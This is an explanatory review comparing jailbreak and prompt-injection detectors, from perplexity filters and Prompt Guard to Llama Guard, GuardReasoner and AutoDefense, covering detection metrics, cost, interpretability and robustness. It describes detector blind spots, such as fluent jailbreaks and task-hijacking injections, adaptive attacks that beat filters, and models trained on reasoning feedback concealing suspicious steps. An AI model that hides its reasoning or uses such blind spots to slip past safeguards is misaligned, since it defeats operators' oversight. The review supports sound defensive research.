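# Jailbreak detectors compared: cost, interpretability and robustness to unseen attacks

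## What jailbreak detectors do and how they can be compared

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and they take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A jailbreak detector is a check, separate from the model's own refusals, that flags a prompt or a response as a jailbreak or as harmful. Many papers call these detectors guardrails or safety filters. When a detector flags something, the operator usually replaces the answer with a stock refusal, but a flag can also trigger a second check or a log entry.

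*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of detectors, distinguishes several types of jailbreak: prompts that people write by hand, prompts that an automated search optimises, prompts that another language model composes, requests that hide their purpose (for instance, by translation into a rarely used language) and attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. The same harmful request can look quite different from one type to the next, which is a large part of why detection is hard.

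Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but a further check is useful because some attacks still succeed. Part of that training consists of composing attacks and teaching the model to resist them. This addresses failures that somebody has already found, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers keep finding new ones. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. That figure is for prompt injection, a related kind of attack, so it gives only a rough idea of how many jailbreaks get past refusal training.

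When a model has a detector, an attack has to get past the detector and also draw a harmful answer from the model. If the model gave in to 10% of attacks, the detector missed 10%, and the two failures were independent, only 1% of attacks would get through both. In practice the failures overlap, because a disguise that works on the model may also work on the detector, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even several layers can be defeated by attacks designed to break each of them. A detector is still worth having. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), current filters can often block most existing jailbreaks, especially those designed without a filter in mind, so studies that tested attacks on a model without a filter may have overstated their success.

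Detectors are also practical because an operator can retrain one without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can offer the same model with more or less protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable, the generally available one, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

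### Where a detector can sit

A detector in front of the model takes only the prompt as input. It can block an attack before the model starts computing an answer, but it has to infer the user's intent, which many jailbreaks are designed to obscure.

A detector placed after the model reads the finished answer, often together with the prompt. It has more evidence to work with, because a successful attack has to produce harmful content in some usable form. But the user sees nothing until the model has written its answer and the detector has read it. Wang and colleagues expect this delay to be worst for methods that have the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and then compare the results.

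The remaining position is inside the model, where a detector uses numbers that the model produces while processing the text. Only someone who has the model's parameters can put a detector there, which means the developer or anyone running an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download). An operator can also use several positions at once.

### The four families

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a second survey, covers 272 studies of attacks and defences. It sorts detectors by whether they examine the input, the output or the model's inner state, and divides the last group into those that use hidden states and those that use gradients. Detectors that read text also differ in whether they use one program or several to reach a verdict. This gives four families: single-program text detectors, multi-program text detectors, hidden-state detectors and gradient detectors.

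A surface classifier reads only the text of the prompt or the response. The simplest ones compute a statistic such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model and so helps detect the gibberish that some automated attack searches produce. Others are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to label text as safe or unsafe. An ordinary chatbot model instructed to judge whether a message is harmful is also a surface classifier. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 text-reading detectors, some specialised and some general-purpose. A surface classifier needs no access to the internals of the model it protects, so a company can use one with a model it rents from someone else.

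A multi-agent screen also reads text, but it divides the work among several language-model calls with different roles. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), an input agent compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, and an output agent compares the model's response with a store of responses typical of successful jailbreaks. A third store holds summaries of attack strategies from papers and technical reports. Such a screen can work without access to the protected model's internals, but it needs more computation per message because each role that calls a language model adds another model run.

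A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers each layer produces for every token the model processes. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages these sums over all the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes are attractive because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra work. A probe requires access to the model's internals and fits only that model, so it has to be trained again if the operator replaces the model.

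Gradient methods detect jailbreaks using the gradient of a loss. A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from some chosen text, such as a sentence agreeing to help. Its gradient lists the rates at which the loss would change if each parameter, or each number in the input, changed slightly. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts tend to give different gradients, and a gradient method turns the difference into a score. GradSafe, for instance, compares the gradient for a new prompt with a reference gradient from unsafe prompts. These methods need the model's parameters and usually the machinery used for training, which ordinary use of a model does not involve.

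### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

Most detectors give each message a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless messages it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so neither is very informative alone. In the jailbreak tests of Waibl and colleagues, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Many of those prompts were hard cases, harmless requests presented in the form of a jailbreak. Someone who thinks a detector should flag that form even when the request is harmless would not count them as false alarms.

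Calibration is the choice of the threshold from sample data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the usual procedure out formally. It starts from a limit α on the false-alarm rate and a sample C of harmless messages. If s(x) is the score of message x, the threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the sample:

τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

With 1,000 sample messages and a limit of α = 1%, τ is set so that ten of them score above it. The detection rate for an attack family, a group of jailbreaks made by the same technique, is the share of its prompts with s(x) > τ. The false-alarm rate in deployment will match α only if real traffic resembles the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on tidy, curated prompts often produced far more false alarms than intended on messages from real users.

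Many papers report AUROC rather than results at a single threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every attack above every harmless message gets 1.

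AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless messages, 950 score below every attack and 50 score above every attack. AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But a 1% limit on false alarms allows only ten harmless messages above the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than every attack's score, and the detector catches none of them. With a 5% limit, it can catch them all. This example is artificial, but Tehabsim and colleagues found real detectors with high AUROC that caught almost none of some attack families at a 1% limit.

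Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that pass the detector and also get a harmful answer from the model. This rate depends on both the detector and the model. It may be low because the model refuses by itself or, as Hong and colleagues observed, because the model could not carry out the disguised request. They also found that the rate changed with the information they gave to the automated judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. The detection rate is therefore a better measure for comparing detectors.

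### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so about one flagged message in 112 is an attack.

The share of flags that are correct is the precision. With p for the share of attacks in the traffic (the base rate), d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

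precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

which comes to about 0.9% here. To expect much more from a detector with such good-looking rates is to commit the base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct by models, traces to the rarity of the malicious event. The formula also shows where improvement pays. Perfect detection would add ten catches and leave the 10,000 false alarms where they were, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would remove some 9,000 of them.

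*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same calculation to defences against faked audio and video. With one attack per 1,000 interactions, a tenfold cut in false alarms raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. A detector's AUROC, unlike its precision, stays the same however rare attacks become. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a measured example from detectors of hijacked AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf but that an outsider has redirected to other purposes. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases.

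How bad this is for a given service depends on the base rate, which operators seldom know precisely, and on what happens when a message is flagged. *PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, at which the detector in the example would have a precision of about 89%. Ten thousand refusals to innocent users are a serious nuisance, but if a flag only sends the message to a more expensive detector, the same 10,000 false alarms mean that the second detector checks about 1% of the traffic. This arrangement, in which a cheap detector checks every message and passes only some to a more expensive one, is called a cascade.

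### Cost

The cost of a detector can mean the computation, memory, money or training it needs, or the delay it adds, and a detector that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

A language model's computation consists of forward passes and backward passes. A forward pass runs a text through all the model's layers to predict the next token. Ordinary use takes only forward passes, one over the prompt and another for each token of the answer after the first. A backward pass starts from a loss computed on the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule, to find the gradient. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass has up to two counterparts in the backward pass, so a backward pass takes up to about twice as much arithmetic.

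A probe adds very little compute, because it uses a forward pass that happens anyway. A second language model needs its own forward passes, and Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the compute. A gradient method typically adds a backward pass. It can instead estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the loss changes, but this takes many extra forward passes.

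Wang and colleagues, who benchmarked guardrails in 2025, measure delay as the system's response time with the detector minus its response time without it. They measure memory as the increase in peak use on the GPU that runs the model. Delay depends on when the check runs as well as how much computation it needs. A check that runs while the model is generating its response may add almost nothing to the wait, but the same check adds its full running time if the model can't proceed until it finishes. Memory can be the tighter limit for a gradient method, because the GPU has to store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

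A faster detector can cost more to run. When Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on plainly harmful requests, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.19 seconds per prompt and the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b took 0.72, but the guard model cost twice as much, at $0.129 per 1,000 prompts against $0.064. The test sent prompts one at a time, which wastes capacity on a rented processor. Sending them in batches cut the guard model's cost to $0.004 per 1,000. The price per prompt therefore depends as much on how busy the operator's machines are as on the detector.

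Detectors differ in how much training they need. A general-purpose model with a judging prompt needs none. A probe requires training a small classifier on labelled examples, while a guard model requires fine-tuning a whole language model. Developers must repeat this training each time they update the detector, and new attacks may require an update.

### Interpretability

People may want an interpretable detector to show how it computes its score, or to give reasons in words.

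A perplexity filter's score is fully traceable, since it summarizes how improbable each token was and anyone can look up which tokens raised it, but it doesn't show why the message might be dangerous. A simple probe is harder to classify. An engineer can trace its score to particular tokens and activations, but a single activation seldom has a plain meaning. A multi-agent screen may leave a readable record of what each agent concluded, but every sentence in that record is produced by billions of operations that can't be traced. Wang and colleagues use one yes-or-no category, explainability, for methods that offer either kind of insight. They grant it to both perplexity filters and the guard model Llama Guard, so the category is too coarse for choosing between them.

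Being able to trace how a detector computes a score mainly helps the people who maintain it. Tehabsim and colleagues reconstructed part of one detector's scoring from its formula and found that three badly formatted examples in its reference data were distorting how it ranked one family of attacks. A written explanation would probably not have revealed this. Written explanations are more useful to a reviewer who has to decide quickly whether a flag was fair, or to a user who wants to know what went wrong.

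But the reason a detector gives may not be the real cause of its verdict. A language model generates the explanation, and even a plausible explanation may not describe the computation that led to the decision. Some early detectors gave the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation cannot have caused the verdict. Newer ones write out their reasoning first, which means it can influence the verdict. But the model may equally have reacted to one alarming word in the prompt and generated an argument to fit.

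The evidence on whether a detector's stated reason reflects what drove its verdict comes mostly from general models rather than detectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls monitoring a model's written reasoning effective for spotting flaws but potentially unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on feedback about its written reasoning may lead it to conceal suspicious steps. Detectors built from the same kind of model probably have the same problems. A direct test is to change only the feature of the message that the stated reason cites and see whether the verdict changes.

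### Robustness to unseen attacks

The easiest test of robustness uses new prompts from a known family of attacks. The developer trains the detector on part of a collection of attacks and measures detection on the rest. The new prompts share a technique with the training examples, and often a template or an author too, so a detector can do well by recognising features unrelated to harm. Waibl and colleagues found a related problem in their test of harmful requests, some of which a model from the company Mistral had written. A different, small Mistral model scored about 97% in the first run. After they paraphrased those requests, no other system's score changed much, but the small model's fell to 94%, a slight drop due to authorship alone.

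A harder test uses unseen attacks, which come from a family or dataset that nobody used to build or tune the detector. Tuning includes setting the threshold, so attacks no longer count as unseen if a developer adjusts the threshold after looking at them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) follows this rule with attacks from eleven sources. It sets thresholds using only known sources, with a 1% limit on false alarms in streams of messages whose source does not change, then tests whether the detector raises an alarm when an unknown source appears. A new dataset can also contain unfamiliar harmless messages, so a fair test reports both attacks caught and false alarms on it.

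The hardest attacks to detect are adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the particular detector. Work reviewed in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) indicates that adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences tested against them. Tehabsim and colleagues and Waibl and colleagues both used fixed collections of attacks, so their detection rates apply to someone who copies a known jailbreak and does not change it when it fails. The same detectors may catch considerably fewer attacks from someone who keeps trying.

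## Classifiers that read the text: perplexity filters, Prompt Guard and Llama Guard

Surface classifiers vary widely in size. The simplest applies one formula to probabilities that a language model already computes, and the heaviest discussed here writes about 200 words of reasoning before each verdict.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks, only a language model and a threshold. As the model processes a prompt, it assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a prompt x of n tokens, the perplexity is

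PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. If each token instead had a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity would be 5,000.

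Some automated attacks add a string of tokens to a harmful request, choosing the tokens for their effect on the model's answer. The string doesn't have to be grammatical, so it is usually gibberish with very high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters on attacks with 20-token strings of this kind, and the filters caught all of them. The same filters passed every harmful request written in plain English, because perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is. Jailbreaks written in good English pass for the same reason. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested instructions hidden in emails, a perplexity threshold similarly worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones.

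Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 80 fluent tokens with a perplexity of 10 and 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt's perplexity is only about 40, and some harmless prompts score higher. A windowed filter computes perplexity for each short stretch and flags the prompt if any stretch is above the threshold, so it would detect the gibberish in this example. In the 2023 tests, attacks revised to get past the plain filter almost always did so, but only about 20% got past the windowed one.

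A perplexity filter can add almost no computation. The protected model already computes token probabilities, and the Gemini report notes that a well-implemented filter might reuse them. An operator who rents a model without access to these probabilities has to run a second model, which can be small.

An operator can trace a high score to particular tokens, which makes false alarms easy to diagnose. A harmless prompt may score high because it contains a part number, a typo or text in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but also lets more gibberish through.

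### Prompt Guard and other small encoders

Detecting fluent jailbreaks takes a classifier that has learned from examples. Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a small encoder, which is a language model that turns a text into numbers and generates no text of its own. Each token's numbers depend on the words after it as well as the words before it. A final layer combines them into one number z for each label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. With two labels, the attack score is

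p = exp(z_attack) / ( exp(z_attack) + exp(z_safe) )

If z_attack is 2 and z_safe is −1, p is about 0.95.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, an encoder that comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, on inputs cut to at most 512 tokens. It needs one forward pass per message. Since the computation in a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger version takes about 1% of the computation that a model with 8 billion parameters would need to process the same text.

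The score doesn't show why a prompt received it, because it comes from millions of learned weights, and no single weight stands for anything like "asks the model to play a character". Researchers sometimes look for indirect clues. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, to recognise jailbreaks. They then used a different, smaller encoder to pick out the keywords that set jailbreaks apart from ordinary prompts, and found that jailbreaks more often named OpenAI or mentioned ethics. Because the keywords came from a separate model, they describe the prompts but don't show what the fine-tuned classifier responded to.

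A classifier can also work from qualities that people can name. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students interview simulated patients. Six people had rated 2,302 student messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. Earlier work on the platform fed hand-made ratings of this kind directly into a simple classifier. If that classifier is a logistic regression, its verdict depends on a weighted sum of the ratings, so a reviewer can see whether a message was flagged for being irrelevant or for being rude.

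The 2026 version replaces the human raters with four fine-tuned encoders, one for each quality. This makes the system practical, but a reviewer can inspect only the last step. The reviewer may see that a low relevance score led to a flag, but not why the encoder gave that score. The encoders' predictions accounted for 50% to 61% of the variation in the human ratings, and the errors carried through to the verdicts. The held-out test used 281 messages, 61 of them jailbreaks. The published rates imply that logistic regression caught 53 jailbreaks with 10 false alarms when it used human ratings, and 52 with 22 false alarms when it used predicted ones.

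In this study, "jailbreak" has a broad meaning that includes wandering off the task or behaving unprofessionally. One attempt by a student that the system missed was a question about a patient's family history followed by "Any clowns?" Medical relevance is a useful signal on a platform with one purpose, but a general chatbot has no single task, so its operator would have to find other qualities to rate.

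### Llama Guard

Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a guard model that classifies text as the encoder does, but it is much larger and also labels the kind of harm. According to *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Meta made the first version by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on 13,000 examples. Llama Guard 3 is based on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. It supports eight languages and can process 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a very long conversation.

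Llama Guard receives the text to be judged and a list of harm categories. It generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a category code. For the same text, an 8-billion-parameter guard model needs roughly 90 times as much arithmetic as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Generating the short answer adds only a few forward passes.

An operator might use the category to decide how to respond, answering a message flagged for self-harm with a helpline number and sending one flagged for malware to a security team. But the category explains little about the verdict, because thousands of different messages fall under the same category and Llama Guard generates it after the verdict. Liu and colleagues argue that guard models built around hand-written categories struggle with new kinds of harm.

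### GuardReasoner

Liu and colleagues designed GuardReasoner to address both weaknesses. It generates step-by-step reasoning before classifying whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. Because it describes the harm in free text, it does not depend on a fixed list of categories.

The guard models started as Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained in two stages. In the first, they learned to reproduce the reasoning and labels for about 127,000 examples. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, wrote the reasoning, about 460,000 steps in all. It received the correct labels along with the text, so it was justifying answers it had already been given. In the second stage, each guard model answered each example several times. Where some answers were right and others wrong, further training made a right answer and its reasoning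 more probable relative to a wrong one. Examples with more wrong answers got more weight, up to 20% above normal.

The reasoning makes the detector slower. Liu and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter version with a model of the same size trained to give only labels. The reasoning version generated 260 tokens per query instead of 17, and took 35.8 milliseconds per query instead of 13.9 on one data-centre GPU. The time rose much less than the token count, probably because the software processed many queries at once. A single user waiting for one verdict would notice a larger difference, because the model generates tokens one after another. Training the reasoning version took about 43% more GPU time, not counting GPT-4o's work.

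On 13 test sets, GuardReasoner's largest version had an average F1 score of 84.1, against 63.3 for Llama Guard 3 and 67.5 for the label-only model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here written as a percentage. Much of the gap between GuardReasoner and the label-only model comes from the task of recognising refusals, on which the label-only model scored 56.6. Another label-only model, trained on only one of the four datasets, scored 87.7 on the same task. Something in the mixture of datasets apparently hurt the first label-only model, so the lack of reasoning alone can't explain its low average.

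Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training examples with and without the reasoning, keeping everything else the same. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had more training, reached 82.05, so the whole reasoning procedure gained at most 0.63 points over training without reasoning, which takes much less compute. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that Na trained on the same examples, scored slightly higher, at 82.90.

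Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning model's computation, counting each generated token as a full pass over the whole input. Servers normally store and reuse the results for earlier tokens, so the real difference in computation is probably smaller, though LeanGuard may still be much faster.

The difference in accuracy is much greater when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning model's scores clustering near 0 and 1. Many harmless messages then score as high as harmful ones, and moving the threshold does little to separate them.

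### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

Na tested whether GuardReasoner's reasons influence its verdict by having the model regenerate them several times for the same input and taking a majority vote of the verdicts. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the model's activations at the point where it gives its verdict, then applied the probe to earlier points. The probe's estimate of the probability of harm was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is usually determined before the model writes any reasons, and that the reasons merely justify it.

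*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) applied the same resampling test to a reasoning guard model that handles images as well as text. Only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed. The length of the reasoning had almost no correlation (−0.03) with whether the verdict was right.

These tests show that the exact wording of the reasons matters little. They are weaker evidence that the reasons don't affect the verdict, because a model that explains the same message several times will probably make much the same points each time, and the verdict would then stay the same even if it depended entirely on those points. A stronger test would replace the reasons with an argument for the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changes to match. Na did not do this, and nobody appears to have published such a test for GuardReasoner.

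Reasoning guard models sometimes identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", or answer "unsafe" after reasoning that gives no grounds for it (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). *ConsisGuard*, the paper that describes these errors, reduced both partly by discarding training examples in which the verdict did not follow from the reasons. That should make the reasons and verdict more consistent, but consistent reasons can still be a justification for a verdict the model had already reached.

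Shorter explanations are easier to test. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built ARBITER, a guard model that argues for the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a prompt and then compares them. When its verdict is "unsafe", it lists the words in the prompt on which the verdict rests. Islam and colleagues tested whether the verdict depended on those words and report that it did. They say that developers of earlier reasoning guard models generally have not tested their explanations this way. The result supports ARBITER's word lists but does not show that its longer arguments drive the verdict.

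Explanations that play no part in a classifier's verdict may still help a human reviewer, but they can also sway one. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel GuardReasoner's apparent errors after showing them its verdicts and explanations. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 68.5 to 69.4. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the procedure was bound to favour GuardReasoner because the reviewers looked only at cases where it disagreed with the label and read its explanations before deciding.

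### Attacks of an unfamiliar type

Hawkins and colleagues tested their fine-tuned BERT on types of jailbreak absent from its training data. They had about 1,480 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts, most of them from one collection. They sorted the jailbreaks by the kind of argument each one made. For each of the five most common types, they trained the classifier on all the other types and tested it on the one left out.

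When the training and test prompts came from the same mix of types, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. It did nearly as well on types left out of training, catching 96% of prompts that ask the model to play a character, 96% to 100% of three types that claim special privileges, and 92% of prompts that offer an ethical argument for breaking the rules. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the three privilege types resemble each other, so leaving out one still left two similar types in the training data. The ethical appeals had no similar type there, and the classifier missed a larger share of them than of any other type left out.

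The results probably overstate how well the classifier would handle a new technique. People had labelled the type of only some of the jailbreaks, and classifiers with just over 80% accuracy labelled the rest, so the training data may still have contained some examples of the type meant to be excluded. The study also left out gibberish and prompts in languages other than English. The jailbreaks in the collection also seem easy to detect, since a classifier that used only weighted word counts caught 95.7% of jailbreaks in the test on familiar types. Vocabulary may therefore be enough to detect a new type from the same collection too.

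*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents a harder test called BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA that predates the BELLS-O of Waibl and colleagues. BELLS varies the harmfulness of a request separately from its form. It has 990 plain prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them, made using simple re-encodings of the text, fictional stories and automatic generation by another model. Half of a detector's score comes from avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts, a quarter from detecting harmful jailbreaks and a quarter from detecting plain harmful requests.

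Specialised detectors did badly. Prompt Guard and a similar product, LLM Guard, caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well against stories and automatically generated jailbreaks but caught none of the re-encoded ones. Some detectors flagged anything in the form of a jailbreak, even if it asked for a hot chocolate recipe. General models from early 2025, given only an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign, did better than all the specialised detectors. In a small trial with 100 prompts, a vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% but required three model calls per message.

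Testing Prompt Guard on plain harmful requests is a little unfair, since Meta built it to recognise attacks, not dangerous topics. BELLS argues that an operator needs protection from both. The comparison covers only a handful of products and tests Llama Guard only on plain prompts, where it did worse than the general models. The results therefore support using a capable general model as a judge, but they don't show how Llama Guard compares on jailbreaks.

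The same tests also show why a separate check is useful even when the same model answers the prompt and judges it. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a request that it classified as harmful or refused one that it classified as benign. Mistral Large did this on more than 50% of prompts.

Biswas studied how detectors with a fixed threshold perform when the type of attack changes. He tested the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and a comparable encoder from ProtectAI. For each, he chose the threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on a standard collection of direct prompts, and kept it for all the other tests. These included ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an instruction hidden in a document redirects the model. Some injections inserted scams or misinformation. Others hijacked the task by changing the form or language of the output, and contained nothing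 harmful in themselves.

| Test set | ProtectAI v2: missed / false alarms | Prompt Guard 2, 86M: missed / false alarms | Prompt Guard 2, 22M: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (used to set the threshold) | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Injections with harmful content | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Injections that hijack the task | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |

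Prompt Guard 2 had low miss rates on jailbreaks, but its false alarms were 17 to 20 times as frequent as intended. On injections that hijack the task, the larger version missed 96% of attacks even when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms on harmless documents of the same kind. In a controlled experiment, Biswas found that the score depended on how harmful the wording was and hardly changed when the instruction was inside a document. Prompt Guard 2 therefore scores an innocently worded instruction as safe wherever it appears.

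The title *Confidently Wrong* refers to the scores of the attacks that the detectors missed. On average, the detectors gave these attacks a probability of at least 99% of being safe. This is partly because the thresholds were so low (0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2) that any missed attack had to have a tiny score. But Biswas found that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, by a factor of two to thirty. In a cascade where the first detector uses little compute and passes on only messages with intermediate scores, these attacks will never reach the second detector.

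A common check on whether scores match real frequencies can miss large errors on attacks when it averages over harmless documents too. On injections with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an average error of only 0.06 over attacks and harmless documents together, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The combined average was low because harmless documents outnumbered attacks by about 13 to 1.

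Biswas also tried a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. At its fixed threshold, it missed 80.5% of the injections that hijack the task, more than the larger Prompt Guard 2 model did. Yet its AUROC on them was 0.91, against 0.63 for Prompt Guard 2. A better threshold could therefore catch many of the attacks the judge missed, while Prompt Guard 2 would need different training.

### Jailbreaks that are already public

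*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* reports the most favourable results for text classifiers. The study used 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. It applied ten published attack methods to seven models and ran six filters on the resulting prompts. Five of the filters also checked the models' answers. Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter.

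That criterion is easy to satisfy because one of the six filters, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless prompt too. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which served as a judge. It missed at most 9% of attacks for any combination of method and model, and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. It was also expensive, at about $9.60 per 1,000 samples. Llama Guard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts, but it missed between 0% and 48% of attacks, depending on the method and the model attacked. False alarms often came from prompts about sensitive subjects, such as a request for a poem about the Holocaust.

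BELLS found that Prompt Guard missed many plain harmful requests, but here it flagged every plain request, harmful or not. The results probably differ because the two teams counted different labels as flags. The original Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and it may well have labelled ordinary requests as injections because they are instructions. Both results could be correct if only one team counted the injection label as a flag. Operators should check which labels were counted before relying on any published figure for this detector.

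As in BELLS, the detector that caught the most attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate was a capable general model. The attack methods were public, and some were years old, so the filters' developers could have learned from them. High detection rates on these attacks are therefore consistent with the failures Biswas found on less familiar ones. They are also little evidence of how well a filter would stop an attacker who adapts to it. When one automated attack took the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation filter into account, its success rate rose from 28% to 88%, compared with 98% without a filter.

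## Screens made of several agents: AutoDefense and GuardrailAgent

A multi-agent screen makes several model calls for every message, while a general model with a judging prompt makes one. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the screen catches more attacks, raises fewer false alarms or leaves a more useful record than the single call would.

### AutoDefense

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the screen that researchers still use as the standard multi-agent comparison, for instance in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). Its agents see only the protected model's finished answer, not the user's prompt, because a prompt that misled that model might mislead them too.

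The system first puts the answer into a template along with OpenAI's content policy. An agent called the intention analyser describes the purpose behind the answer. A second agent, the prompt analyser, then guesses which questions could have produced it. From an answer about starting a car without a key, it might guess "How do I hotwire a car?" The guess should leave out the disguise the attacker put around the request, and a safety-trained model can usually recognise the bare question as harmful. A judge then reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid, and the system replaces an invalid answer with a refusal. A coordinator passes messages between the agents. Zeng and colleagues also built a version in which one agent works through the same three steps in a single call.

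In the main test, GPT-3.5 answered 390 harmful questions five times each, all under the same type of jailbreak, and gave harmful answers 55.74% of the time. Three agents running on Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, cut this attack success rate to 7.95%. Llama Guard, given both prompt and answer, cut it to 21.28%. The three-agent result was strong in 2024 for a small model with no special training, but the single agent cut the rate to 9.44%. That was 97% of the reduction three agents achieved, and it took 2.8 seconds per answer instead of 7.0.

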